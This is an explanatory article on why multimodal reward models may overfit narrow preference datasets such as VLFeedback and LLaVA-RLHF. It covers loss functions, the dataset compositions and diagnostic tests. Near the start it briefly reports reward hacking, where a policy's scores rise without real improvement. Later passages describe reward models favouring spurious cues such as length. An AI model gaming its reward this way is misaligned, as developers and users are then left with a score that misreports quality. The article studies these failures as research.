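# Overfitting in multimodal reward models trained on narrow preference data

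## Multimodal reward models and the claim that they overfit

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph, a bar chart or a geometry problem. Developers train it first on a very large collection of images and text, then on examples of questions with good answers, and often, at the end, on comparisons in which a judge marks the better of two answers to the same question. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers train a second model, called a multimodal reward model, on their verdicts and use it to score new answers.

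Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers, or to train the answering model (the "policy") to give answers that score well. A reward model that ranks answers wrongly on some kind of question will not help with those questions, and may do harm.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) spread from text-only models to multimodal ones in 2023. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe their model, LLaVA-RLHF, as the first successful use of RLHF on images. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are statements about an image that the image does not support. One test question was about the gender of the person riding a motorcycle. The motorcycle was parked with nobody on it, but two earlier models named a gender anyway. The team also encountered reward hacking, a common problem with reward models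 in which the policy's scores rise but human judges see no improvement. In preliminary runs, their reward model was too weak to catch some of the policy's hallucinations.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (February 2025) argued in *MM-RLHF* that most multimodal reward models have learned from too narrow a range of examples, mainly everyday photographs and conversation, and so give poor signals in mathematics, chart reading and specialised fields.

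### From answering to scoring

Multimodal reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of an image, a question, and two answers, with the better one marked. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a picture of a miniature railway in a park. One answer describes a small train with six cars, and the other describes a small train with four red cars. The train has four cars, so the label favours the second answer.

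To make a scalar reward model, which outputs one number per answer, developers start from a finished vision-language model. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, a connecting layer maps those vectors into the space that the model uses for words, and a language model processes the whole sequence. The top layer converts the resulting internal state into a score for every word in the vocabulary, which the model uses to choose its next word. Developers replace that layer with a much smaller one that outputs a single number. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the components of the internal state. Sun and colleagues read the number at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, because that is the only position in the answer where the internal state can depend on the image, the question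 and the complete answer.

Everything beneath the new layer comes from the original model, so a reward model starts with whatever ability the original had to interpret a bar chart. It has to learn from the preference pairs how to connect that ability to a score. Much of the dispute over narrow data is about how far a connection learned on photographs carries over to charts.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

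The training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r_better and r_worse for the scores of the two answers. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give, the probability that the better answer wins the comparison is

exp(r_better) / (exp(r_better) + exp(r_worse)) = sigmoid(r_better − r_worse),

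where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for the pair, the quantity that training pushes down, is

−log sigmoid(r_better − r_worse).

Suppose a reward model gives the four-car answer 1.2 and the six-car answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the probability is sigmoid(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. If the model ranks the answers correctly with a gap of 3, the loss is about 0.05. The loss never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it by widening the gaps on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

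The formula uses only the difference between the answers' scores. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same quantity to each score, if it depends only on the question, leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 1.2 on a chart question therefore need not mean the same thing as a score of 1.2 on a holiday photograph, and the scores are informative only for comparing answers to the same question.

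The formula does not include the reason for the label. A reward model can lower its loss on the railway pair by counting the cars, or by using a text-only shortcut, such as a turn of phrase that happens to go with better answers in the training set. The total loss is an average over the training pairs, so if the set contains no charts, training puts no direct pressure on how the model ranks answers about charts. The model will still score those answers, but how good the scores are depends on how well its learning generalises.

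### Reward models that write their verdicts

A generative reward model keeps the word-prediction layer and uses it to give its judgment. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model receives an instruction, the image and question, and both answers, and must produce a label, A or B. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, so a probability of 0.69 again gives a loss of 0.37. Many recent versions write out their reasoning before the label, and *MSRL* describes a general shift in the field from scalar to generative designs.

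Xiong and colleagues' LLaVA-Critic is a model of this kind. For the railway pair, it ranks the four-car answer higher and lists the other answer's miscount as the main reason. It can also score a single answer, and it gives the four-car answer 85. The order of the answers can change the result of a comparison, so Xiong and colleagues run every pair in both orders when they use the model to produce training data. A scalar model doesn't have this problem because it scores each answer alone.

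Some reward models are hybrids. The one in *MM-RLHF* first writes a critique of the answer, and a scoring layer then turns the answer and critique into a number. *VideoRewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for video questions, classifies this design as "semi-scalar".

The later *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes scalar reward models as fast but opaque. It says generative ones are easier to interpret and often more robust against overfitting, but need more compute to run. The remark about overfitting is a general description of generative models, and the comparison that follows measures benchmark accuracy without testing overfitting separately. The remark is also in slight tension with *MM-RLHF*, which bases its claim of overfitting on LLaVA-Critic, a generative model.

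### Measuring and using the scores

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. The measure ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so 1.2 against 0.4 counts the same as 1.2 against 1.19. Li and colleagues use it on prompts each with one chosen and one rejected answer, as *RewardBench* (2024) does for text-only models.

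Accuracy on a test set is a proxy for what developers want, which is a better policy, and high accuracy is a good sign mainly when the test resembles the reward model's intended use. For text-only models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) observe in *RewardBench 2* that progress in evaluating reward models had not brought matching progress in their downstream usefulness, although accuracy on their own, harder benchmark correlates strongly with downstream performance.

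Best-of-N, the simplest use of a reward model, samples N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If one of eight answers is correct, a perfect reward model always selects it, while a random one selects it one time in eight. If all eight are wrong, the selected answer will be wrong regardless of the reward model.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself, rewarding it for high-scoring answers while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. But because the penalty only limits drift in the answers, it doesn't help when the questions are unlike those the reward model was trained on.

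DPO, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective, reward minus penalty, and show that at its optimum the reward of an answer equals

β × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)),

plus a term that depends only on the question. Here π is the probability that the trained policy gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term is the same for both answers, so it drops out of the gap. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the scores, and training the policy becomes a matter of classifying pairs correctly.

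DPO doesn't use a reward model inside the training loop, but its preference pairs still need labels. A reward model can supply them, and when it gets a pair backwards, the policy trains on a reversed label. Xiong and colleagues sample several answers per question, run LLaVA-Critic on every ordered pair (twenty comparisons for five answers), and train on the best and worst answers. In one experiment in *MM-RLHF*, the policy produces eight answers by default, and a reward model ranks them to create the DPO pairs.

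### What the claim says

Zhang and colleagues make the claim twice, in different strengths.

Zhang and colleagues title their evaluation of reward models "Existing reward models exhibit significant overfitting", but they base this general claim on one model, LLaVA-Critic. It does considerably worse than GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, on a test drawn from their own new dataset. They are more cautious in the text than in the heading, writing that this is "likely" due to overfitting to training data made up mostly of conversation and real-world images.

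The claim reappears in a discussion of self-improvement, in which a policy answers questions, a reward model ranks the answers, and the policy trains on the ranking. Zhang and colleagues think this does not yet work in all cases for small vision-language models, for two reasons. First, the policy is sometimes too weak. On some hard multiple-choice questions, all eight of its answers were wrong. Second, they write that most existing reward models learned from datasets of limited diversity "such as VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF", which centre on natural images and human dialogue, "raising concerns about overfitting". They say such models "fail to provide effective reward signals" on preference data from mathematical reasoning, chart understanding or other specialised fields.

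So the failure is stated as fact and the explanation as a concern, at least outside the heading. That seems right, because one can observe a bad ranking directly, whereas overfitting is a theory of what caused it. The first of the two reasons also matters, because a policy that never produces a correct answer will fail to improve at mathematics however good its reward model is.

LLaVA-Critic is also a slightly odd example of a model trained on narrow data. Xiong and colleagues took its roughly 40,000 comparisons from VLFeedback, LLaVA-RLHF and one similar dataset, but they added about 73,000 ratings of single answers, some of them on text-heavy images, academic questions and medical images. Its training data is narrow mainly in the comparisons, if at all.

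### Four premises

The claim runs together several statements that could be true or false separately:

1. The preference datasets in common use are narrow.
2. Reward models trained on them rank answers badly outside the kinds of question those datasets cover.
3. The narrowness of the data is the cause of the bad ranking.
4. Broader data, ranked by humans, repairs it.

A preference dataset can be narrow in its image types, task types, sources of answers or grading criteria, and wide in other respects. Once it is clear what to count, checking for narrowness is mostly a matter of counting. If charts, diagrams, documents and scans are nearly absent, that supports the premise that the dataset is narrow. A substantial share of them would count against it, even if most of the images were photographs, since nobody knows in advance how many chart pairs are enough.

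Bad ranking can be tested by measuring pairwise accuracy for each type of question. If the premise is right, a reward model should do well on held-out pairs from its own dataset (an in-distribution test) and drop towards 50% on mathematics or charts (an out-of-distribution test). A low score on mathematics isn't enough to show overfitting, because those pairs may be harder for all reward models. If reward models with broad training drop by as much on the same pairs, that counts against the premise.

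The premise that narrow data causes the failures is the hardest to establish. A reward model might misrank chart answers because its parent model cannot read charts, in which case the preference data are mostly not the cause. It might also have learned text-only shortcuts. These can come with narrow data, but Li and colleagues argue that even large, diverse datasets contain many of them, including some that people cannot see. Faulty labels could also be the cause. Comparing published reward models will not settle the question, because they differ in parent model, amount of data and source of labels. A clean test would hold the parent model, labelling method and number of pairs fixed, and vary only the range of questions. If a wider range did not improve performance on new kinds of question, that would suggest narrowness was not the cause.

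The proposed repair both broadens the questions and introduces human rankings. If the combination matters, accuracy in mathematics and charts should rise more than it does with equally broad machine-made labels, or with human labels on the old narrow range. The test pairs also need to come from a source other than the old and new datasets. A reward model trained on a new dataset has an advantage on any test drawn from it, so beating older models there is weak evidence of a repair. Even a real improvement would not establish its cause, because new data can help by bringing cleaner labels or by teaching the model to read charts.

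## What VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF contain

Zhang and colleagues name two very different datasets, VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF. VLFeedback has more than 80,000 questions from ten sources, with answers from twelve models, one of which also scored the answers. LLaVA-RLHF has about 10,000 questions from one source, with answers from one model and judgments from crowdworkers.

A preference dataset can be narrow in at least five ways. Nearly all its images may be of one type, such as photographs. Its questions may cover only one or two tasks, such as describing a scene. One model may have written all the answers, so the reward model learns nothing about other models' mistakes. One judge may have supplied all the labels, so the reward model also learns that judge's errors. And the judge may have applied only one criterion, such as whether an answer mentions things that are not in the image.

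Zhang and colleagues mainly criticize the image types and task types, but the other three dimensions matter for the same reason. A dataset with many charts could still produce a poor reward model for charts if every label came from a judge that misreads them.

### The questions in VLFeedback

Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Silkie*, introduced VLFeedback with 80,258 instructions (questions or requests) about some 65,000 images. A later version, which Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, describe, adds 2,127 red-teaming instructions, which try to provoke harmful answers. That brings the total to 82,385. All of the instructions come from existing collections:

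- SVIT (22,823) and LLaVA (19,614): descriptions, reasoning and conversation about general images
- LLaVAR (13,770): images with a lot of text in them, such as documents and logos
- LRV (12,357) and ComVint (2,384): hard visual reasoning and questions with misleading premises
- LLaVA-Med (5,861) and PMC-VQA (2,364): biomedical and medical images
- RTVLM (2,127): red-teaming
- M3IT (687): academic tasks such as captioning and image classification
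- PCA-EVAL (398): choosing an action in a physical or simulated environment

The two general collections, SVIT and LLaVA, supply 52% of VLFeedback's instructions. If LRV and ComVint also count as general, the figure is 69%. Text-rich images account for 17% and medical images for 10%. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that VLFeedback centres on general images and conversation, but more than a quarter of its instructions concern text-rich or medical images, and a critic would expect a specialised field like medicine to be missing.

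The phrase "human dialogue" is also a little misleading. The conversations in SVIT and LLaVA read like a person chatting with an assistant about a picture, but ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote both sides, working only from written descriptions of the images.

The criticism holds up better for mathematics and charts, because none of the ten collections is dedicated to either. The broader collections may include a few examples, since LLaVAR's documents could contain the occasional chart and M3IT covers dozens of academic tasks. But Li, Xie and colleagues took only 20 examples of each M3IT task, so no single task can have contributed much.

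An experiment in the VLFeedback paper suggests that examples making up a small share of a dataset may have little effect. Training a model called Silkie on all of VLFeedback with DPO made no significant difference to safety. The paper attributes this to the scarcity of red-teaming examples, which are 2.6% of the total. Training on those examples alone raised the model's score for resisting jailbreaks (attempts to get round its safety training) from 2.14 to 5.31. Silkie is a policy, so this is only indirect evidence about reward models. If the result also holds for them, the academic and action-choosing questions, at under 1% each, add very little breadth. The text-rich and medical questions are far more numerous.

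### The answers and labels in VLFeedback

VLFeedback is most diverse in the models that wrote its answers. For each instruction, Li, Xie and colleagues randomly picked at least four models from a pool of twelve and collected an answer from each. The pool contains GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, and eleven open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, four of which are versions of LLaVA. Four answers make six possible pairs, and the dataset has about 399,000 preference pairs in total.

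Most of these models were weak at mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, for instance, scores 26.7 on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions about images. So even if VLFeedback contained many mathematics questions, a lot of the pairs would probably compare two wrong answers. A reward model can learn from such pairs which wrong answer reads better, but not what a correct solution looks like.

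GPT-4V supplied all the labels. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether the answer agrees with the image) and ethical considerations. Li, Xie and colleagues averaged the three ratings and treated the answer with the higher average as the better one in each pair.

The ethics rating does little to separate ordinary answers. In *Silkie*, all twelve models average above 4 for ethics, while their averages for helpfulness run from 1.51 to 4.54. The ratings for helpfulness and faithfulness have very similar distributions, and Li, Xie and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V's rating of one influenced its rating of the other. The three ratings may therefore mostly reflect a single general impression of quality.

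Averaging the scores can rank the worse answer higher, as in an example about a photograph of cattle in a barn. One answer says in a single sentence that the main objects are a cow and a calf. The other is a long, rambling description that wrongly calls the picture black and white and mentions ear tags. GPT-4V flagged the black-and-white error but still gave the long answer 4 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, an average of 4.0. It marked the calf as an error and gave the short answer 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2.3. All the human annotators preferred the short answer. They considered the ear tags a hallucination and the long answer poorly written.

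In *Silkie*, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators on 83.1% of 100 randomly chosen comparisons. In the 2024 test, it agreed with them on 76% of 200 comparisons, and the annotators agreed with each other equally often. Li, Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V can stand in for human judges. That is reasonable for the dataset as a whole, but the evidence is weaker for the specialised parts, because a random sample of 200 would contain only about 33 comparisons on text-rich images and 20 on medical ones. The annotators were volunteers who knew the guidelines, and volunteers can agree about a medical image and still be wrong.

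GPT-4V also graded its own answers, and gave them the highest average score, 4.70 against 3.95 for the next model. Li, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour detailed answers and answers that share its own characteristics. To test whether the labels held any further information, they also trained their model on two sets of crude labels, one in which the preferred answer was always GPT-4V's and one in which it was always the longest. Before training, the model scored 1,439 on the perception half of MME, a general benchmark. Training on the real labels raised this to 1,540, while the crude labels lowered it to 1,210 for GPT-4V's answers and 1,334 for the longest. The real labels therefore contain more than authorship or length, although part of the fall with the GPT-4V labels came from the trained model writing detailed answers where the benchmark asked for a fixed format.

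### LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues built their preference data from the LLaVA conversations, which also supply almost a quarter of VLFeedback. They set aside 60,000 conversations for preference modelling and reinforcement learning, and used 10,000 of these for the human comparisons. For each of the 10,000, their own supervised version of LLaVA wrote two new final answers, given the conversation up to that point. The two answers therefore differ only because the model picks its words with some randomness.

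The images come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. Its main categories include people, animals, vehicles, food, furniture and kitchens. The dataset fits the description "natural images and dialogue" at least as well as any other preference dataset.

Crowdworkers first had to say which answer had fewer hallucinations, and they considered which was more helpful only if the answers tied. Li, Xie and colleagues list visual faithfulness as the dataset's only criterion, which slightly understates its range.

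The LLaVA-RLHF dataset is small partly because people labeled it. Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for the 10,000 comparisons, or 30 cents each. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated four answers to each instruction on three criteria, at a cost of about 0.4 cents per instruction.

Sun and colleagues gave their reward model human-written text along with the image, both in training and in use. For questions about COCO photographs, they added the photograph's five human captions. For questions from A-OKVQA, a dataset that requires outside knowledge, they added three explanations of the correct answer. The reward model could then compare the policy's response with this text. For example, a response that mentioned a dog when none of the captions did could indicate an error.

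The reinforcement-learning stage covered more kinds of question than the comparisons did, adding 12,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and 10,000 yes-or-no questions to 50,000 LLaVA conversations. Sun and colleagues penalised the policy for choosing the wrong option on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and for long answers throughout. With the captions, explanations and penalties in place, the policy's score on their hallucination benchmark rose from 1.8 to 2.1.

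The reward model can rely on this reference text only when the questions are of a familiar kind. Each photograph already had five human-written captions, and the multiple-choice questions came with an answer key. A new chart or engineering drawing has neither unless someone supplies them. LLaVA-RLHF is therefore narrow both in its 10,000 comparisons and in the reference text its reward model was built to use.

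### POVID and RLHF-V

Two other datasets from the same period often appear beside these, and both concentrate on hallucination.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, created POVID from about 17,000 examples in the LLaVA collection. The tasks are captioning, simple questions about images and logical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues treated the original LLaVA answer as the better one and had GPT-4V rewrite it with mistakes to produce the worse one, so nobody compared the answers to decide which was better.

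For captions, GPT-4V added objects that often appear with those in the image, changed the relationships between objects, or altered attributes such as colour. One photograph shows two men in a small boat with a television. In the original caption, one man is rowing and the other is watching the television. In GPT-4V's version, the men have fishing poles and are both watching the television. For reasoning questions, GPT-4V put errors into the reasoning and changed the final answer where the new reasoning required it.

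The method is cheap and leaves little doubt about which answer is worse. But every pair contains an original answer and a GPT-4V rewrite, so anything that distinguishes the rewrites from the originals also predicts the label. The original answers, which are treated as correct, can also contain errors. Sun and colleagues point out that GPT-4 wrote the LLaVA conversations from captions and object locations, and sometimes produced text that did not match the image.

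*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) instead builds preference pairs by correcting flawed answers. Its prompts, about 1,400 in total, come from an existing instruction dataset and from image-description requests that GPT-4 wrote. A model called Muffin answered them, and human annotators corrected the hallucinated parts. Each pair ranks the corrected answer above the original. The corrected answers average 64 words, with 2.65 corrections each. Of the corrections, 41% concern objects, 20% positions, 17% numbers and 10% attributes, and the rest concern actions and miscellaneous errors.

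Yu and colleagues justify this design by dividing the difference between two answers into three parts: the behaviour that people actually prefer, shallow features that happen to go with the better answer, and random variation in wording. When annotators rank two separately written answers, all three parts are mixed together. When they correct only the faulty words, most of what changes should be the behaviour that matters. However, the resulting label can express only a preference for fewer false statements about the image.

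The dataset later grew, and the version that Li, Wen and colleagues used in *The Devil Is in the Details* has 5,665 instructions. They found that, on average, a reward model trained on VLFeedback, POVID or RLHF-V ranks held-out pairs from its own dataset much better than pairs from the other two.

Li, Xie and colleagues considered RLHF-V too narrow. To support this, they trained one policy on its 1,400 pairs and another on 1,400 pairs from VLFeedback. The RLHF-V pairs reduced hallucination but lowered scores on MM-Vet, a test of combined skills, and on the cognition half of MME. The VLFeedback pairs raised scores on MM-Vet and the perception half of MME, and left cognition and hallucination about the same. The two sets were the same size, but they also differed in their questions, answer models and labellers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth.

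In October 2024, Li, Xie and colleagues presented VLFeedback as the broad alternative to LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V. Four months later, Zhang and colleagues listed it as an example of limited diversity, but they also reused prompts from it and from LLaVA-RLHF in their own dataset.

### LLaVA-Critic's training data

The overfitting claim is based on LLaVA-Critic, which Xiong and colleagues trained on about 113,000 examples. Of these, 40,100 are comparisons of two answers. VLFeedback supplies 25,000 of the comparisons (62%), LLaVA-RLHF 9,400 (23%) and RLHF-V 5,700 (14%). None come from POVID.

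For 20,000 of the VLFeedback pairs, Xiong and colleagues required a gap of more than 0.6 between the average ratings, so these are fairly clear-cut. The other 5,000 are ties, in which the two answers had the same ratings on all three criteria.

If the VLFeedback pairs have the same mixture of questions as the whole dataset, about 4,200 of them concern text-rich images and about 2,500 concern medical images, which together would be about a sixth of all LLaVA-Critic's comparisons. The required gap may have changed that mixture, but the comparisons are not all about photographs.

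The remaining 72,782 examples are ratings of single answers. They cover 18,915 image-question pairs from eight collections, all of which also appear in VLFeedback, so they add no new source of images. Most of the answers also come from VLFeedback. The grading criteria are new. Xiong and colleagues borrowed them from the marking instructions of seven benchmarks, which cover conversation, detailed captions, hallucination and combined skills. About 9,300 ratings use the MM-Vet instructions, and their questions come only from the text-rich, medical, academic and action-choosing collections.

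GPT-4o provided the scores and explanations for the ratings. For the comparisons, it wrote reasons for the existing labels. Only the 15,100 pairs from LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V, or 13% of the training set, have labels based on human preferences.

The age of the models that wrote the answers may matter as much as the type of image. Most of the answers that LLaVA-Critic was trained to compare came from the 2023 models in VLFeedback's pool. Zhang and colleagues tested it on answers from much stronger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose mistakes are likely to be subtler. LLaVA-Critic could do badly on such pairs even if its training images had been very varied.

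### Where each dataset is narrow

The table lists each dataset as wide, mixed or narrow on the five dimensions. These ratings are judgments based on the counts and methods above. In the labeller row, "narrow" means that every label came from a single model or rule.

| Dimension | VLFeedback | LLaVA-RLHF | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image type | Mixed: general, text-rich and medical; no chart collection | Narrow: COCO photographs | Narrow: images from the LLaVA collection | Probably narrow: images for general chat and description |
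| Task type | Mixed: conversation, description, reading, medical questions; no mathematics collection | Narrow: conversation | Narrow: captions, simple questions, some reasoning | Narrow: description and general questions |
| Source of answers | Wide: twelve models, though mostly small ones from 2023 | Narrow: one model | Narrow: original LLaVA answers and GPT-4V's rewrites | Narrow: originally one model, with human corrections |
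| Labeller | Narrow: GPT-4V | Wide: human crowdworkers | Narrow: the original answer always wins | Wide: human annotators |
| Grading criteria | Mixed: three ratings, two of them closely related | Mostly narrow: hallucination first, helpfulness to break ties | Narrow: hallucination | Narrow: hallucination |

The premise that common preference datasets are narrow therefore holds for LLaVA-RLHF, POVID and RLHF-V on almost every dimension, except the labeller in two of them. They also overlap, which limits the benefit of combining them. The LLaVA collection supplies all the questions in LLaVA-RLHF and POVID and 19,614 of those in VLFeedback. Together, these make up about 40% of the questions in the four datasets.

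VLFeedback is narrow in that it has no dedicated source of charts or mathematics, and one model supplied all its labels. But it has over 8,000 medical questions and nearly 14,000 about text-rich images, so if a reward model trained on it fails on medical images or documents, the cause cannot simply be a lack of such images.

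## Overfitting, distribution shift, shortcuts and missing skill

Zhang and colleagues attribute a reward model's poor performance on their test to "overfitting", but at least five different faults could produce that result. The reward model may have memorised its training pairs. What it learned may not carry over to new kinds of question. It may rely on a cue, such as length, that works only in its own training set. The model it was built from may be unable to read charts. Or whoever labelled the training pairs may have ranked them wrongly. More varied data would fix some of these faults but barely help with others.

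In an invented example, a bar chart shows a shop's sales in four quarters, and the third bar is the tallest. A reward model scores two answers to the question of which quarter had the highest sales. It gives 0.4 to the short, correct answer, "The third quarter." It gives 1.2 to a fluent paragraph that describes the axes, remarks on steady growth through the year and wrongly concludes that sales peaked in the fourth quarter. Any of the five faults could be responsible, so telling them apart takes more tests.

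Most of those tests compare pairwise accuracy on different sets of pairs. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a correct ranking, so a reward model that gives every answer the same score does no better than guessing. Below, acc(train) is accuracy on the training pairs, acc(held-out) on unseen pairs from the same dataset, and acc(new) on pairs from another source.

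### Strict overfitting

In the strict sense, a reward model overfits when it ranks its training pairs much better than unseen pairs from the same dataset. The measure is

acc(train) − acc(held-out).

A reward model overfits, in the sense used in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), when it ranks answers well on its training examples but badly on held-out examples from the same collection. When judging answers about a chart, for example, it might favour "the fourth quarter" because it memorised a training chart with similar colours where that was the right answer.

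Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how the Bradley-Terry loss can cause overfitting. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and a dataset compares the first answer with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. Labels are partly random in the Bradley-Terry model, so the single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third answer. If it does, raising the third answer's score always lowers the loss, and a fully trained reward model ranks that answer first. In this simple setting, the error disappears as the number of comparisons grows, provided their mix stays the same.

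If a preference dataset has thousands of photographs and only a handful of charts, a reward model could fail on charts and still have good overall held-out accuracy, because charts hardly count towards it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, also warns that a model can have high average accuracy and fail systematically on a subgroup. To detect this, developers would need to measure held-out accuracy on the charts alone.

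Strict overfitting does occur. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a commercial language model, describes reward models that memorised heavily and whose performance collapsed on the second epoch (a second pass through the same data). The developers therefore used each set of pairs only once. But in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias, accuracy on unseen pairs hardly fell even after five epochs.

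Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured. Zhu and colleagues focus on the loss on unseen pairs, which can get worse while accuracy stays the same. If the reward model goes from scoring the wrong response in the chart pair 0.8 higher to scoring it 3 higher, the loss on that pair rises from 1.17 to 3.05, but accuracy counts one mistake either way.

### Failure to transfer under distribution shift

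A distribution shift is a difference between the pairs a reward model was trained on and the pairs it has to rank. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes prompt shift, where the questions change, from response shift, where a different model writes the answers. Zhang and colleagues' test of LLaVA-Critic involved both.

A shift is a fact about the data, and some reward models cope with it perfectly well. The fault is a failure to transfer, which shows up as a large value of

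acc(held-out) − acc(new)

when held-out accuracy is good. For example, a reward model trained on photographs may have learned to check whether the things an answer mentions are in the picture. Both quarters are on the chart's axis, so this check finds nothing wrong with either answer, and small differences in wording decide the ranking. The reward model would do well on held-out photographs and close to chance on charts.

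Accuracy can drop on a new dataset even when the subject stays the same. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained text-only reward models on one helpfulness dataset and tested them on others. A model trained on HelpSteer3 did well on held-out pairs, but its accuracy dropped substantially on Anthropic Helpful, which has different questions, answer styles and annotators.

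A drop in accuracy can also mean that the new pairs are harder. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for language models that act as judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs of answers from GPT-4o and 44.8% on pairs it had written itself. The judge was the same both times, so the drop alone says little about its training. A fairer test compares two reward models with the same parent on the same new pairs:

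acc(new, after training on similar pairs) − acc(new, after training on the old pairs).

If a reward model scores 55% on unseen charts after training on photographs but 85% after training on chart pairs, the photographs prepared it poorly for charts. If it scores 55% in both cases, the charts may be too hard for its parent model.

### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training set and in held-out pairs from the same source, but not elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small neural network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position instead of shape. It did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

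*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) applies the idea to reward models and separates the qualities people want in an answer from spurious features such as length, tone and agreement with the user. A reward model that learned to reward length in training loses accuracy on pairs where length no longer correlates with quality.

One can measure reliance on a cue by splitting the test pairs into those where the cue points to the better answer and those where it points to the worse one:

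acc(cue agrees with label) − acc(cue conflicts with label).

If the two groups are equally hard, a reward model that ignores length should do about equally well on both. Li and colleagues use a broader version of this comparison, in which the cue is the output of a second reward model trained without images.

In the chart example, the long, wrong answer may win because long answers usually won in training. To check, one can cut it to "The fourth quarter", or add true remarks about the axes to the short, correct answer, and score the pair again. If the correct answer now wins, the reward model was responding to length or to the fluent padding that came with it. If the wrong answer still wins, another feature of the wording could be responsible, and the next step is to score the pair without the image. If removing the image barely changes the scores, the reward model was ranking the text alone.

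Testing on a new subject won't always expose a shortcut. In *Generalization Analogies* (2023), a text-only reward model trained on requests for Python code reached 84% accuracy on questions about US history. The paper calls such results misleading. On six of 15 other shifts, which were designed to detect particular wrong lessons, even the better training methods scored near or below chance. A reward model that favours fluent answers will do well on any subject where the better answers are also more fluent, so a good test needs pairs in which the more fluent answer is wrong.

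### Missing skill

Sometimes the parent model can't do the task, such as comparing the heights of bars or following a proof, whatever preference data comes later. One can test this by asking the model such questions directly and measuring c, the share it answers correctly. For a scalar reward model, the questions have to go to its parent.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) treats a judge without an answer key as solving the question itself and then checking whether the answer in front of it agrees. It assumes that the judge's wrong solutions are spread evenly over the other possible answers. The same assumptions can be applied to a pair with one correct and one wrong answer. If the judge guesses when neither answer matches its own solution, and there are k possible solutions, then

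pairwise accuracy = ½ + (k × c − 1) / (2 × (k − 1)).

There are four quarters, so k is 4. A parent that picks the right quarter 70% of the time (c = 70%) would have a pairwise accuracy of 80%. A parent that guesses has a c of 25% and would have a pairwise accuracy of 50%, however well its reward model handles photographs.

Experiments with text support the general idea. In *JudgeBench*, models judged solutions about as accurately as they solved the problems, except in coding, where they were consistently better at solving. *S2J* (2025) found that models with different abilities judged about equally well once they had the correct answers, which suggests that their ability to solve the problems had limited their judging. But it also found that models often misjudged solutions to problems they could solve. So if the parent cannot answer the chart question, missing skill is a likely cause. If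 it can, the reward model failed to use a skill that the parent had.

Removing the image can't distinguish a reward model that can't read the chart from one that can but has learned to ignore it, because either may give much the same scores without the image. Asking the parent model the question separates the two cases.

### Label error

The annotator may have liked the long answer and never checked the bars. A reward model trained on many such labels will rank the long answer higher, and in doing so it will have learned exactly what its data taught it. The measure is the error rate

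ε = (labels that disagree with a trusted judgment) / (labels checked).

A trusted judgment is easy to get for the chart because anyone can look at the bars. Held-out accuracy won't reveal the fault if the same annotator labelled the held-out pairs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such errors are common in machine-made labels because current models miss fine differences between answers. Their own annotators took over eight minutes on average for an image question with long answers.

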